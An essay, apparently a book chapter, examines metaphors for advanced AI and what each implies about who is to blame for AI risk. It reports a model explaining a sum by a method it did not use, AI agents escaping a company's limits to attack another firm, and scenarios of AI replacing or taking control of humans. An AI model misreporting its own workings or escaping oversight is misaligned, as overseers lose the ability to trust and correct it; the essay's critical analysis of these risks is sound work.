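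By October 2026 Tegmark was calling superintelligence a new species. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026) reports an interview in which he defined a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself. That definition is too broad, since a computer worm would meet it. His claim about robots supports the comparison better. Robots that surpassed humans in mind and body could clear land, build factories and make more robots, so they would no longer need us, which was also the condition Butler set in 1863. Tegmark said that AI companies are in effect building such a species. He didn't suppose it would hate anyone. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres and people defended their homes, the robots might see them as an obstacle and call the result self-defence.

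Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, went further and accused people inside the companies of holding a philosophy that makes extinction easier to accept. His target in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) is total utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, no matter whose. Suppose that AIs can feel, and that a unit of electricity can give an AI more pleasure than it can give a human. A total utilitarian would then have a reason to give the AIs everything. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. Hendrycks finds even this revealing, because he thinks utilitarians who couldn't have both would choose the AIs. (If the resources were a galaxy's, 0.01 percent would still be vastly more than humans have now.)

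He connects the theory to the companies through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. His evidence includes a house that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, shared in 2016 with a co-founder of two of the movement's main organisations, and two marriages between Anthropic staff and leading effective altruists. This shows that these people know each other well, but not what they think about extinction, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse it. He worries that if the public voted to keep humans in charge for good, a utilitarian who thought this would waste an enormous amount of future happiness might be tempted to release AIs that could take control, accepting some risk that everyone would die.

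For now, Hendrycks wants AIs to follow "eigenism", the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. He thinks that once AI can do most AI research, the US government may have good reason to block utilitarian "insider threats" within the companies. He doesn't explain how officials would distinguish dangerous utilitarians from those who just give generously to charity.

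Effective altruists replied in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One commenter pointed out that the movement worries almost obsessively about human extinction, and added that utilitarians can also want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. Another objected that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because he dislikes where it leads, though slave owners would also have disliked where it leads. A third argued that even someone who wanted a universe full of happy AIs would need to work out how to give AI the right goals, since a superintelligence with arbitrary goals wouldn't aim at anyone's happiness. Eigenism was also criticized for seeming to approve of the closeness people often feel to their own sex or nation.

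The reply about extinction has support from an effective altruist who disagrees with most of the movement about whether to speed AI up or slow it down. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett complains that slowing AI has become a "sacred" value among effective altruists. But the reply doesn't refute Hendrycks's argument. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humans might carry it on. Some people who want faster AI use this point to argue that effective altruists who favour delay are quietly putting their own species first. If so, the movement's members are less willing to see humans replaced than their theory implies they should be.

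### Purpose and negligence

Most people who accuse AI companies accuse them of carelessness. A company that loses control of its AI by accident, or in a race it would rather not run, doesn't want anyone to die. Its leaders are like Feinberg's drunk driver, who hopes everybody gets home, and the charge against them is negligence at most. Someone who builds a successor to replace humans is accused of intending that result. They can't plead that they failed to foresee it, and pleading that a rival would have done it first would help them little.

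The remedy also depends on the builder's purpose. Evidence that AI controls don't work gives a careless builder a reason to stop. But a builder who wanted AIs to replace humans could decide not to use even perfect controls, so research on controlling AI wouldn't protect anyone from that person. The public would need a say in who may build such systems.

Hendrycks's accusation falls between purpose and negligence. The people he accuses wouldn't aim at extinction, but they might knowingly accept a greater risk of it for something they valued. We don't object when surgeons risk killing patients for the patients' own good, because the patients agreed, but most of the people at risk here haven't agreed and would get nothing in return. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, comes closer to alleging purpose when he calls the companies "likely motivated"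 by anti-humanistic visions.

To estimate how many AI builders want a successor, Hendrycks relies on guesses by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch thinks that about 5 percent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10 percent because AI will be morally better. By these estimates, which are not survey results, at least 85 percent hold neither view. A *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted by Slashdot likewise called wanting a successor a niche position, though one with influential believers.

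People in the industry also have a reason to hide the view. Michael Druggan, who worked at Musk's xAI, posted opinions of this kind and soon announced that he no longer worked there because of what he had written about "AI philosophy". Hendrycks takes this as a sign that others keep quiet. He may be right, but it is equally a sign that at least one AI company doesn't want to employ people with these views, or doesn't want the public to know that it does.

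It also isn't always clear who should count as wanting machines to replace humans. The forum essay *Unpicking Extinction* tried to summarise the views of effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, and found no bias in favour of humans in their writings. A reader replied that their best-known spokesman, Guillaume Verdon, didn't believe what the essay attributed to him. Sutton includes enhanced humans among the successors. In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of an interview series, Faggella asks what would make a successor to humanity "worthy", which implies that some wouldn't be. Surveying AI researchers only on whether machines should one day succeed humans would group all these people with anyone who would be fine with everyone dying.

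## The message from space and the summoned demon, from 2014

In the spring of 2014, a Hollywood film about superhuman AI prompted a warning in the British newspaper *The Independent* from the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. That October, Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that "we are summoning the demon". The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* noted that Hawking's essay had already attracted attention that year, and predicted that Musk would cause twice as much controversy.

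The scientists' article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), included a joke that other speakers took up. Suppose a superior alien civilisation announced that it was coming in a few decades' time. It would be absurd just to tell the aliens to ring when they got here and promise to "leave the lights on". The four thought that people were doing more or less this about AI, because hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was seriously studying the risks. As an argument, it goes like this:

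1. If a superior civilisation were due in a few decades, its arrival could be the best or the worst thing that ever happened to humanity.
2. What people did beforehand could affect which it was.
3. It would be irrational to know this and do nothing.
4. Machines smarter than humans may also arrive within decades, with equally high stakes and time to prepare.
5. So it is irrational to do almost nothing about them.

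Few people would dispute the first three steps, so the argument depends on the fourth. The scientists supported it by saying that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a brain does, and that a machine smarter than its designers could keep improving itself. Those are reasons to think such machines are possible, but they don't show when to expect them. The argument does show that indifference to a large danger is irrational once you know about it. That was worth saying to people who had no counterargument but weren't worried. Almost anyone can feel alarmed about an alien fleet, but the writer Sam Harris complained that most people seemed unable to feel suitably alarmed about AI, according to *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016).

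Russell later turned the message into an email. In his opening statement to a US Senate hearing in July 2023, printed as *AI Regulation* (2023), he recalled that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Russell said that ignoring Turing was like answering the aliens' email with "Humanity is currently out of the office." He added that humanity was now back at its desk and had read the email. He told the story again that September at a London technology festival. Taylor (2023) reports in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* that, in this version, the aliens had been writing for about ten years to say they would come in a decade or two.

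The comparison leaves out the people who build AI, since nobody on Earth made the alien fleet, paid for it or asked it to come. The 2014 article did mention an "IT arms race" and unprecedented investment, but several paragraphs before the aliens. In the joke, humans can only go wrong by failing to respond, and everyone who got the message is equally guilty of that. They are responsible for preparing, but not for causing the danger.

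The aliens also say when they will arrive, but Russell didn't believe anyone could give a date for AI. *Russell's Human Compatible*, Robin Hanson's review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, quotes him as calling the arrival of superintelligence "inherently unpredictable" and offering a cautious guess of about eighty years.

### A fleet and a machine, both due in ten years

A hypothetical example shows why the fixed date matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 40 percent and falls by one percentage point for every year of preparation. If a fleet is due in ten years, people who start preparing now will face a 30 percent risk when it arrives, whatever else they decide. If builders plan to switch on a dangerous machine in ten years, the risk will also be 30 percent, but they could reduce it to 10 percent by waiting another twenty years, or to zero by never switching the machine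 on.

| What people do | Risk from the fleet | Risk from the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 40% | 40% |
| Prepare for ten years | 30% | 30% |
| Prepare for ten years, then wait and prepare for twenty more | Not an option | 10% |
| Never let it start | Not an option | 0% |

Answering the email is worth ten points, waiting is worth another twenty, and refusing is worth the last ten. The alien version conveys the urgency of answering, but it leaves out the options of waiting and refusing.

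Shorter deadlines make the alien version more frightening while leaving people less to do about it. If the fleet were two years away, preparing for it would lower the risk only from 40 to 38 percent, and a listener might reasonably conclude that it was hardly worth the trouble. The same calculation for a machine two years away is a reason to delay it.

The example favors delay because it assumes that somebody spends the extra twenty years preparing and can learn what they need without building the machine. It also ignores the harm that waiting could do. The 2014 article suggested that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and someone dying of a disease now might prefer a 30 percent risk to a wait of twenty years. Refusing to build the machine works only if every builder refuses. These are all reasons to debate delay, but people who picture AI as an alien fleet never get as far as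 that debate.

Harris shows how easily the alien comparison can leave out people's choice to build AI. In a radio programme transcribed on Tingroom, he credited Russell with a version in which the aliens write that they will arrive in 50 years and tell people to get ready. Harris said we are in that situation because it is "a seeming inevitability" that we will produce superhuman intelligence. But humans would be the ones producing it, and Harris didn't explain why they couldn't stop.

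Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI. According to *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns*, an episode of the interview series Keen On America, he thinks people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. He also thinks that the AI revolution was inevitable and that without him it would have come perhaps a week later. The customers in Čapek's *R.U.R.* could have made a similar argument about their small orders for robots. On the numbers above, a week of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by about a fiftieth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that is an expected saving of about 1.5 million lives.

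In October 2026 Hinton told *The Guardian* that "we're creating alien beings" and have only a couple of years to adapt. By saying "creating", he acknowledges that people build AI, but adapting is what people do about something they can't prevent. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day the interview appeared, Hinton also joined about 400 scientists who want a global body to decide how securely companies must contain AI models capable of hacking, and to keep a record of failures.

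Hinton was also answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction wasn't grounded in science. Huang has a point about the number, since Hinton admits it means nobody has a clue. Hinton replied that you wouldn't get on a bus if someone told you it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. The bus is a better comparison than the telescope because people can decide not to board it.

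Taking the aliens literally can lead to the opposite remedy. In *Hawking/Russell/Tegmark/Wilczek on dangers*, an online forum thread about the 2014 article, one reader suggested that if a few decades were enough to build a friendly superintelligence, humans should build one and let it deal with the aliens. Another reader doubted that it could. The suggestion is a sensible plan for meeting an alien fleet, but the fleet in the comparison stands for superintelligence, so the plan amounts to hurrying to build what the article warned about.

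Some stories about aliens leave room for refusal, because humans can choose whether to look for aliens. They lose that choice only when the aliens are already on their way. In *Intelligent Machines*, the astrophysicist Livio (2015) recalled Hawking's 2010 warning that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy us. Livio wrote that this, combined with Hawking's warning about AI, could imply that people should neither look for such civilisations nor try to build superior machines.

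Russell's remedies don't come from his story. He asked the senators to require a kill switch that operates if an AI system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and to have rule-breaking systems removed from the market. In London he proposed fining the developers of such systems 10 percent of annual revenue, so that the existential risk would fall on the company. He also blamed the technology companies that had spent decades telling governments that regulation stifles innovation. Neither the fine nor the blame could apply to an alien fleet, so a listener who remembers only the email will have forgotten most of what Russell wanted.

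### Aliens as a reason not to worry

In May 2023 AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the alien comparison against the signatories in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous As Preparing for an Alien Invasion*. Omaar complained that they hadn't explained how extinction would happen. Since it is hard to disprove a claim about what might happen, Omaar tested their reasoning on another subject.

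Many astronomers think intelligent aliens may exist, because the universe has billions of galaxies, each with perhaps billions of stars. Some brilliant people have warned that contact would be fatal. Omaar quoted Hawking, who imagined advanced aliens roaming space in search of planets to colonise. Yet no government restricts spacecraft in case they attract a hostile species, or gives defence against aliens the same priority as pandemic defence. Omaar concluded that governments shouldn't slow AI down either, and should use it to improve health care, education and transport.

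Hawking and his co-authors assumed that people would prepare for aliens who had announced a visit, while Omaar assumes that people shouldn't prepare for aliens who haven't. Both could be right, because they disagree about whether humanity has had a message. Omaar is right that a possibility and some worried experts don't amount to a message, and much of the 2014 article's discussion of superintelligence was about what is possible.

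But Omaar's own article mentions companies racing to create "God-like AI", whereas no company is trying to bring aliens to Earth. The signatories in 2023 were worried about work already in progress, some of it their own. Omaar could still reply that the companies will fail or that what they build will be harmless, but that reply needs an argument about AI, which the comparison with aliens doesn't provide. The comparison again leaves out the people building the technology, and this time the omission makes the danger look remote.

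A few people would also reject Omaar's premise. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Naudé (2023) argued that the possible threat to humanity from alien AI is neglected. Someone who agreed could accept that the two cases are alike and worry about both.

### The man with the pentagram

Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" while answering a question on 24 October 2014, at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. In the stories he was thinking of, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he summons, but is wrong. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk*, Musk also said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside the AI he had in mind. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, remarked on the unusual force of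 Musk's language.

Musk began with "we" but soon moved on to "the guy", who is much easier to blame than humanity is. The guy summons the demon on purpose, unlike the fisherman in Wiener's story, who lets the genie out without knowing it is there. He also chooses when to do it, so he could wait or not do it at all, two options that the alien fleet comparison rules out.

The summoner takes precautions, bringing a pentagram and holy water, but his mistake is to trust them. Russell's email is a call to prepare, whereas Musk's story is a warning about someone who has prepared and thinks that is enough. In terms of the earlier numbers, the summoner might believe that ten years of work had cut the risk from 40 percent to 5 percent when it was still 30 percent. Anyone who hears the story would want an outsider to check the pentagram before the summoning.

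Musk asked for something close to that. Some months earlier he had joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which quoted him as increasingly in favour of regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, so that "we don't do something very foolish". His request is milder than the obvious moral of his story, which is that nobody should summon demons even under supervision.

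The story has faults as an account of AI. The summoner works alone, without investors, customers or competitors. The demon is also wicked before anyone summons it, and the summoner can only try to contain it, not change its character. Engineers do affect how an AI system behaves, though they may do it badly, so they have a choice the summoner lacks and bear more responsibility. Musk also used a different image that year, when he hoped on Twitter that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", as Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* reported. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one, so that remark belongs to the replacement framing.

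When Musk spoke at MIT, he had already invested in an AI company, Vicarious, and had explained that he did so to keep an eye on the risks. The next year he co-founded OpenAI. In 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development and said that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make decisions about it. He founded another AI company, xAI, the same year.

The warning can be true despite the irony, just as a smoker can be right about cigarettes. Musk might say that other people were going to summon the demon anyway, so it was better to have someone who feared it involved. That is a serious defence, and many people in AI companies rely on it. But it works only if nobody can stop the summoning, which makes the demon's arrival as fixed as the aliens'. The man with the pentagram could use the same defence, since he also thinks he is the right person to handle the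 demon.

Stuart Russell, who told the story of the email, testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell thought it didn't seem sensible to make these systems more capable, given the possibility of extinction. His view is closer to the moral of Musk's demon story than to that of his own story about aliens.

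### People who mean it literally

Some Christian writers think AI may involve actual demons. *Is Artificial Intelligence Demonic?* (2025) places Musk's remark, which was only a figure of speech, beside the opinions of two of these writers, the English novelist Paul Kingsnorth and the American conservative Rod Dreher. Al-Sibai reports in *More and More Christians Say AI Is Demonic* that most evangelicals have been warming to AI, but a growing minority share this view. The English pastor Tim Suffield reasoned that if the air is full of demons who hate us, AI might be full of them too. By 2026 the subject was familiar enough for *The Atlantic* to publish a profile called *Rod Dreher's Demons* (Worth, 2026).

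The evidence they offer has ordinary explanations. In 2023 Dreher wrote about a video in which a father described his son's conversation with a chatbot. According to RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025), the boy asked the chatbot whether it was a disembodied spirit, and after some back and forth it told him that it was a demon. Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?* adds that the boy was thirteen, that the chatbot was designed to imitate celebrities, and that it promised not to torture or kill him and used smiley faces throughout. A program that plays characters may well start playing a spirit when asked whether it is one. Another Christian writer was suspicious because an image generator drew Satan as a cartoon, which Al-Sibai attributed to the software's content filters.

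Who is responsible depends on the explanation. If the chatbot was playing a part, a company let a thirteen-year-old talk to a product that would claim to be a demon, and parents or regulators can demand that the company change it. If a demon was speaking, the company looks more like the owner of a telephone line that someone else has misused.

Blaming the engineers is also harder. Musk's summoner knows what he is calling up, and his fault is overconfidence. Kingsnorth's engineers mostly don't believe in demons, so they can hardly be overconfident about controlling one. Christianity Today's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* summarizes him as seeing AI "not as invention, but as invocation". In this view, the engineers may be opening a door while they think they are making tools. Their fault would be closer to ignorance, or to worshipping the wrong thing.

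Kingsnorth blames humans too, however. Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness* quotes him as saying that demonic forces would appear through technology because it is the best way to get our attention. But according to The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, what he calls "the Machine" is also "a tendency within us" and a new god that humans themselves have enthroned. The abstract of his essay *AI Demonic* (Kingsnorth, 2023) ends by claiming that everybody must choose how to respond to AI and then act on that choice. A sympathetic review, Wayfare's *Choosing God or the Machine*, calls for repentance. This view spreads guilt at least as widely as the suicide framing does, since it implicates anyone who looks at a phone. It does give each person something to do, although a person can repent without affecting any AI company.

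In *AI*, an article for an evangelical newspaper, the British doctor and ethicist John Wyatt (2026) wrote that language models can on occasion be "a conduit for evil and occult powers". He also criticized the industry on grounds that don't depend on demons existing. He wrote that companies deliberately make AI companions addictive for commercial reasons, that the models have absorbed a vast amount of human cruelty from their training texts, and that many people in the industry are technically brilliant but morally naive. Wyatt uses AI in his own research and hopes that the technology can be redeemed, though he isn't sure how.

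Others who use religious language object to asking whether AI is evil. In *Tools, Not Taskmasters*, a pastor says the question "lets us off the hook", because people can condemn the technology without looking at what it does to those who use it. The essay *demonic possession and artificial intelligence* borrows from Thomas Aquinas and Teresa of Ávila without accepting that demons are at work. It argues that when a demon makes someone see what isn't there, the resulting action is both theirs and not theirs, because they chose it after being deceived. The author thinks technology companies now do something similar to people's attention to make money.

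Talk of higher powers can also suit AI companies. An essay in The Immanent Frame (2026) argues that technologies "do not drop from the sky as immutable gifts from the gods", since people develop them in particular ways and could have developed them differently. It says the belief that AI cannot be stopped or changed is a marketing tool. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, expected AI enthusiasts to answer the Pope's call for adequate regulation by saying that AI is coming anyway and everyone should celebrate. It thought this answer might be an attempt to end the moral debate.

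## Language models as alien minds, 2022 to 2026

The aliens in Stuart Russell's email were still on their way, and they stood for machines that nobody had yet built. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that millions of people were soon using, and some of them began to call the program itself alien. That is a different claim, and it is easier to test because researchers can look inside a language model that already exists.

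### The monster behind the smile

On 30 December 2022 a Twitter user called @TetraspaceWest posted a drawing of two shoggoths, shapeless monsters with many eyes from H. P. Lovecraft's horror novella *At the Mountains of Madness*. According to *Meme in AI*, a message to a mailing list about language, one is labelled GPT-3, the name of a language model that OpenAI had trained to continue whatever text people typed in. The other wears a small smiley-face mask and is labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the further training that turns such a model into a polite assistant. The joke is that this training only masks the monster.

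The drawing of a shoggoth with a smiley face got only about 600 likes in its first two months, according to Know Your Meme's *shoggoth with smiley face artificial intelligence*. Then a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that it wanted to be free and alive. A friend in the industry congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth", according to Farrell and Shalizi's *Behold the AI shoggoth*. Roose later saw the image on an AI executive's laptop. In the passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023), the executive calls it "the most important meme in A.I." The artist told Roose that the drawing meant the model's true nature might be unknowable, not that the model was evil or conscious.

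In Lovecraft's novella, however, shoggoths are labourers manufactured by an older race, not invaders. Like Čapek's robots, they eventually rebel. They have no voices of their own and imitate their masters' voices, which closely resembles what a language model does. The drawing leaves out both the masters and whoever tied on the mask.

Some critics see the monster as advertising. Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, recalls that in 2022 Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who believed that its chatbot had become sentient. Stewartson accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of doing the opposite and embracing a centuries-old myth of hidden entities inside machines. The laptop sticker fits this charge, since executives rarely display images that are bad for business. But the sticker is a joke among colleagues, and the companies sell the smiling mask to customers.

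### An alien civilisation, then immigrants

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades, called for a shutdown of the most advanced AI development. He asked readers to picture a superintelligence as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds" and initially confined to computers, rather than as a bookish thinker that lives inside the internet and sends ill-intentioned emails. At one million times human speed, the aliens would have about 19 years to prepare while two presidents spent ten minutes on the telephone discussing what to do.

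Yudkowsky also compared the contest to a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish, to the 11th century fighting the 21st, and to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, fighting *Homo sapiens*. These comparisons are about power more than strangeness, since people from the 11th century were as human as we are. The chess comparison also helps Yudkowsky respond to critics who ask exactly how AI would kill everyone, because a child can be sure of losing without knowing which move will do it. But Stockfish is built to win, and the two sides in the other comparisons are also already opponents. Many of Yudkowsky's critics doubt that AI would become an opponent at all.

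He expected an opponent because he thought nobody knew how to make an AI care about people. An AI without such care wouldn't hate anyone, he wrote, but people are made of atoms that it could use for something else. He added that a machine could in principle be made to care. So his aliens are dangerous because their makers went ahead without learning how to make them care, which they might one day have done. Readers who remember only the alien civilisation will miss that he blames the makers.

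The historian Yuval Noah Harari has proposed that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence". In his book *Nexus* (2024), he argued that AI is becoming less artificial, because it depends less on human designs, and more alien, because it reaches decisions in ways that humans don't.

By January 2026 Harari had begun to describe AIs as immigrants rather than aliens. In *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a World Economic Forum talk in Davos, he told political and business leaders that millions of AIs would soon enter their countries at the speed of light and without visas. He said they would take jobs, transform the culture and date people's children, and would probably be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States. Harari wasn't sure that the usual complaints were true of all human immigrants, but he said they would definitely be true of AIs.

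Harari's comparison of AI to immigrants draws its force from the debate over human immigration. DW's *From E.T. to GPTs* (2025) points out that "alien" is also a legal word for a foreigner, which the Biden administration proposed replacing with "noncitizen" and US immigration authorities brought back in 2025. Someone who resents that word may distrust a warning built on resentment of foreigners. The comparison is also inaccurate because human immigrants learned their habits elsewhere, whereas a model is trained on much of what the host country has published. Harari was right, though, that somebody sends these AI immigrants and profits from them. A foreign company's model also fits the Latin word to which DW traces "alien", meaning "belonging to another".

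A second story in the same talk makes it much easier to see who is at fault, because the invaders, though foreign and with minds of their own, were invited in. According to legend, Vortigern, a king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it for themselves. Harari complained that leaders understand this about mercenaries but don't see that an AI they bring in to fight a war could also take power from them.

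Harari's descriptions of AI don't always agree. In July 2026 he told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, that AI could be "a great manipulative psychopath". In October, The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that fascism isn't the worst case because "Fascism is still human". But psychopaths are also human, and a good manipulator has to know people well. An AI could have goals foreign to humans and still be thoroughly familiar with ours, in which case "alien" would describe its goals but not its understanding of people.

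### How people grow a language model

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote that AI is "grown, not crafted", which became the best-known slogan for the claim about strangeness. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. Engineers who train a language model can describe how they trained it, but they can't say what most of its billions of numbers do, whereas an engineer who builds a bridge can say what each girder is for.

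The procedure is fairly simple. A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The probabilities depend on those billions of numbers, which start out random. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the untrained model gives "Paris" one chance in 50,000. The training program works out, for each number, whether raising or lowering it a little would have made "Paris" more likely, and moves each one slightly in that direction. Then it goes on to the next word. After trillions of words, nearly all written by people, the model predicts well enough to write recipes, sonnets and computer programs.

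Training by feedback comes afterwards. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and engineers use its scores to adjust the first model towards answers people like. Companies also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and reward whatever reasoning gets the right result. Human writing has less influence on this training, because a program scores the result regardless of whether a person would have reached it the same way.

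MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human games or strategy and after three days played better than any human. AlphaGo Zero fits the word "alien" better than any chatbot does. *The RLHF Book*, a textbook on training by feedback, says in its history of the shoggoth that the joke is now less about the mask that feedback puts on a model than about how little anyone understands these models, especially as companies do more training by trial and reward.

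"Grown" fairly describes how a language model gets its numbers, but it is weak evidence that the model is alien. Sourdough, dogs and children also grow without anyone designing their insides, and most people are comfortable with all of them. The word also makes training sound more natural than it is. People choose the text, pay for the computers, write the instructions for those who compare the answers, and decide when to stop.

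### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The word "biology" in the title fits the view that models are grown rather than built. The researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59. One set of internal components estimated the rough size of the answer, in the low nineties, while another worked out the last digit exactly from the final 6 and 9. The two routes ran in parallel and together gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

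This is the best evidence that the drawing of the mask is accurate. The model learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but it learned to do them through whatever adjustments made the right answer more likely, so its explanation may not match its method. Asking such a system what it is doing is therefore an unreliable way to supervise it.

People also give wrong explanations of their own choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair furthest to the right most often, but explained their choice by its quality. The model's method, estimating an answer and checking its last digit, is unusual but not beyond human imagination. The researchers could explain it with a diagram and needed no new mathematics.

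The same researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the internal activity was the same in all three. Components for smallness and oppositeness activated one for largeness, and language-specific components then supplied the word in the right language. The overlap was greater than in a smaller model, so in this respect the more capable model was no further from human concepts. An alien that had never met humans would have no reason to share our concept of smallness, let alone to represent it separately from the French word.

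Shared concepts don't guarantee shared aims, however. A swindler has the same concepts as the victim and needs them to deceive. The researchers' method also gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. How the model handled the rest is unknown, which is a reason for caution but doesn't mean its workings would look alien if someone understood them.

Odd behaviour needs similar care. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strings of characters that made OpenAI's models evade, insult or babble when asked to repeat them. One string was a Reddit username. The RLHF Book lists their discovery among the moments when people thought they had seen what was under the mask. The likely explanation is that these strings were in the models' vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in their training text, so the models had learned almost nothing about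 them.

### Chimpanzee or golden retriever

In 2024, Matthew Barnett objected to nearly all the comparisons in this argument, especially the one to aliens. He argued that aliens would share no history with us and might not share our social or physical concepts, while AIs would arise inside human society, trained on human data and fluent in human languages. He expected companies to inspect AIs, select among them, and deliberately shape them to do jobs that people do now. He also expected customers to want AIs they could trust, and mostly to get them.

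Barnett also complained that speakers choose whichever comparison suits their conclusion. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had passed on a comparison of AI to a baby chimpanzee or lion cub, which may be charming but still tear off its owners' faces when it grows up. Barnett asked why it wasn't a golden retriever. The chimpanzee illustrates that a well-raised creature *could* turn on its owner, but anyone claiming that AI probably will needs separate evidence that AI resembles the chimpanzee more than the dog.

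One reader defended the alien comparison as an admission of ignorance. We can imagine aliens that are friendly, hostile or uninterested in us, so the reader thought the word shouldn't make anybody overconfident. The reader was more worried that today's chatbots might tempt people to assume that the methods that have kept chatbots fairly safe will keep working. Barnett answered that "alien" brings to mind something much more specific, often a Hollywood species bent on extermination. He seems to be right about how people hear the word. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* reports that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI development doesn't look very different from science fiction films or "Terminator", in which machines try to exterminate humanity.

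Another reader pointed out that Barnett was also relying on an intuition about what the future will resemble when he called his own picture a "straightforward" extrapolation of current trends. The point is fair, though Barnett offered the picture only for contrast and wanted people to argue about detailed claims.

In Barnett's commercial terms, I don't expect customers alone to settle the matter, because they can select only for what they notice.

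A model that behaves well because it shares its users' aims would look the same in a shop as one that does so because it earns high scores. Barnett's argument from a common culture also depends on how companies train their models. The more they rely on trial and reward, as with AlphaGo Zero, the less of our history the models need to share.

### A printing press with tentacles

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 *Science* article, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans grouped large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A chatbot's answer sums up what thousands of writers wrote, much as a price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know. They rejected the comparisons of AI to an alien and to a pet, arguing that it is a mistake to think of large models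 mainly as intelligent agents.

Farrell and Shalizi had already applied this to the shoggoth. They accepted that it was a monster but called it a familiar-looking one, related to the much older monsters of markets and bureaucracies. Markets and bureaucracies have ruined and killed people without anyone quite intending it, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. But people deal with a bureaucracy by asking who runs it and who benefits, and by changing its rules, rather than by negotiating with it as a foreign species.

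The cultural view describes a chatbot that answers questions at least as well as "alien" does. It fits less well when models act on their own for long periods, which libraries don't do. Constantin mentions AI agents that escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton remarked that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue agents that learn to talk to each other. Defenders of the cultural view can answer that a company let those agents loose, as a bank might let loose a faulty trading program. They would still need to explain why thinking of the agents as a kind of printing press makes their behaviour easier to predict.

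### Whether growing something is an excuse

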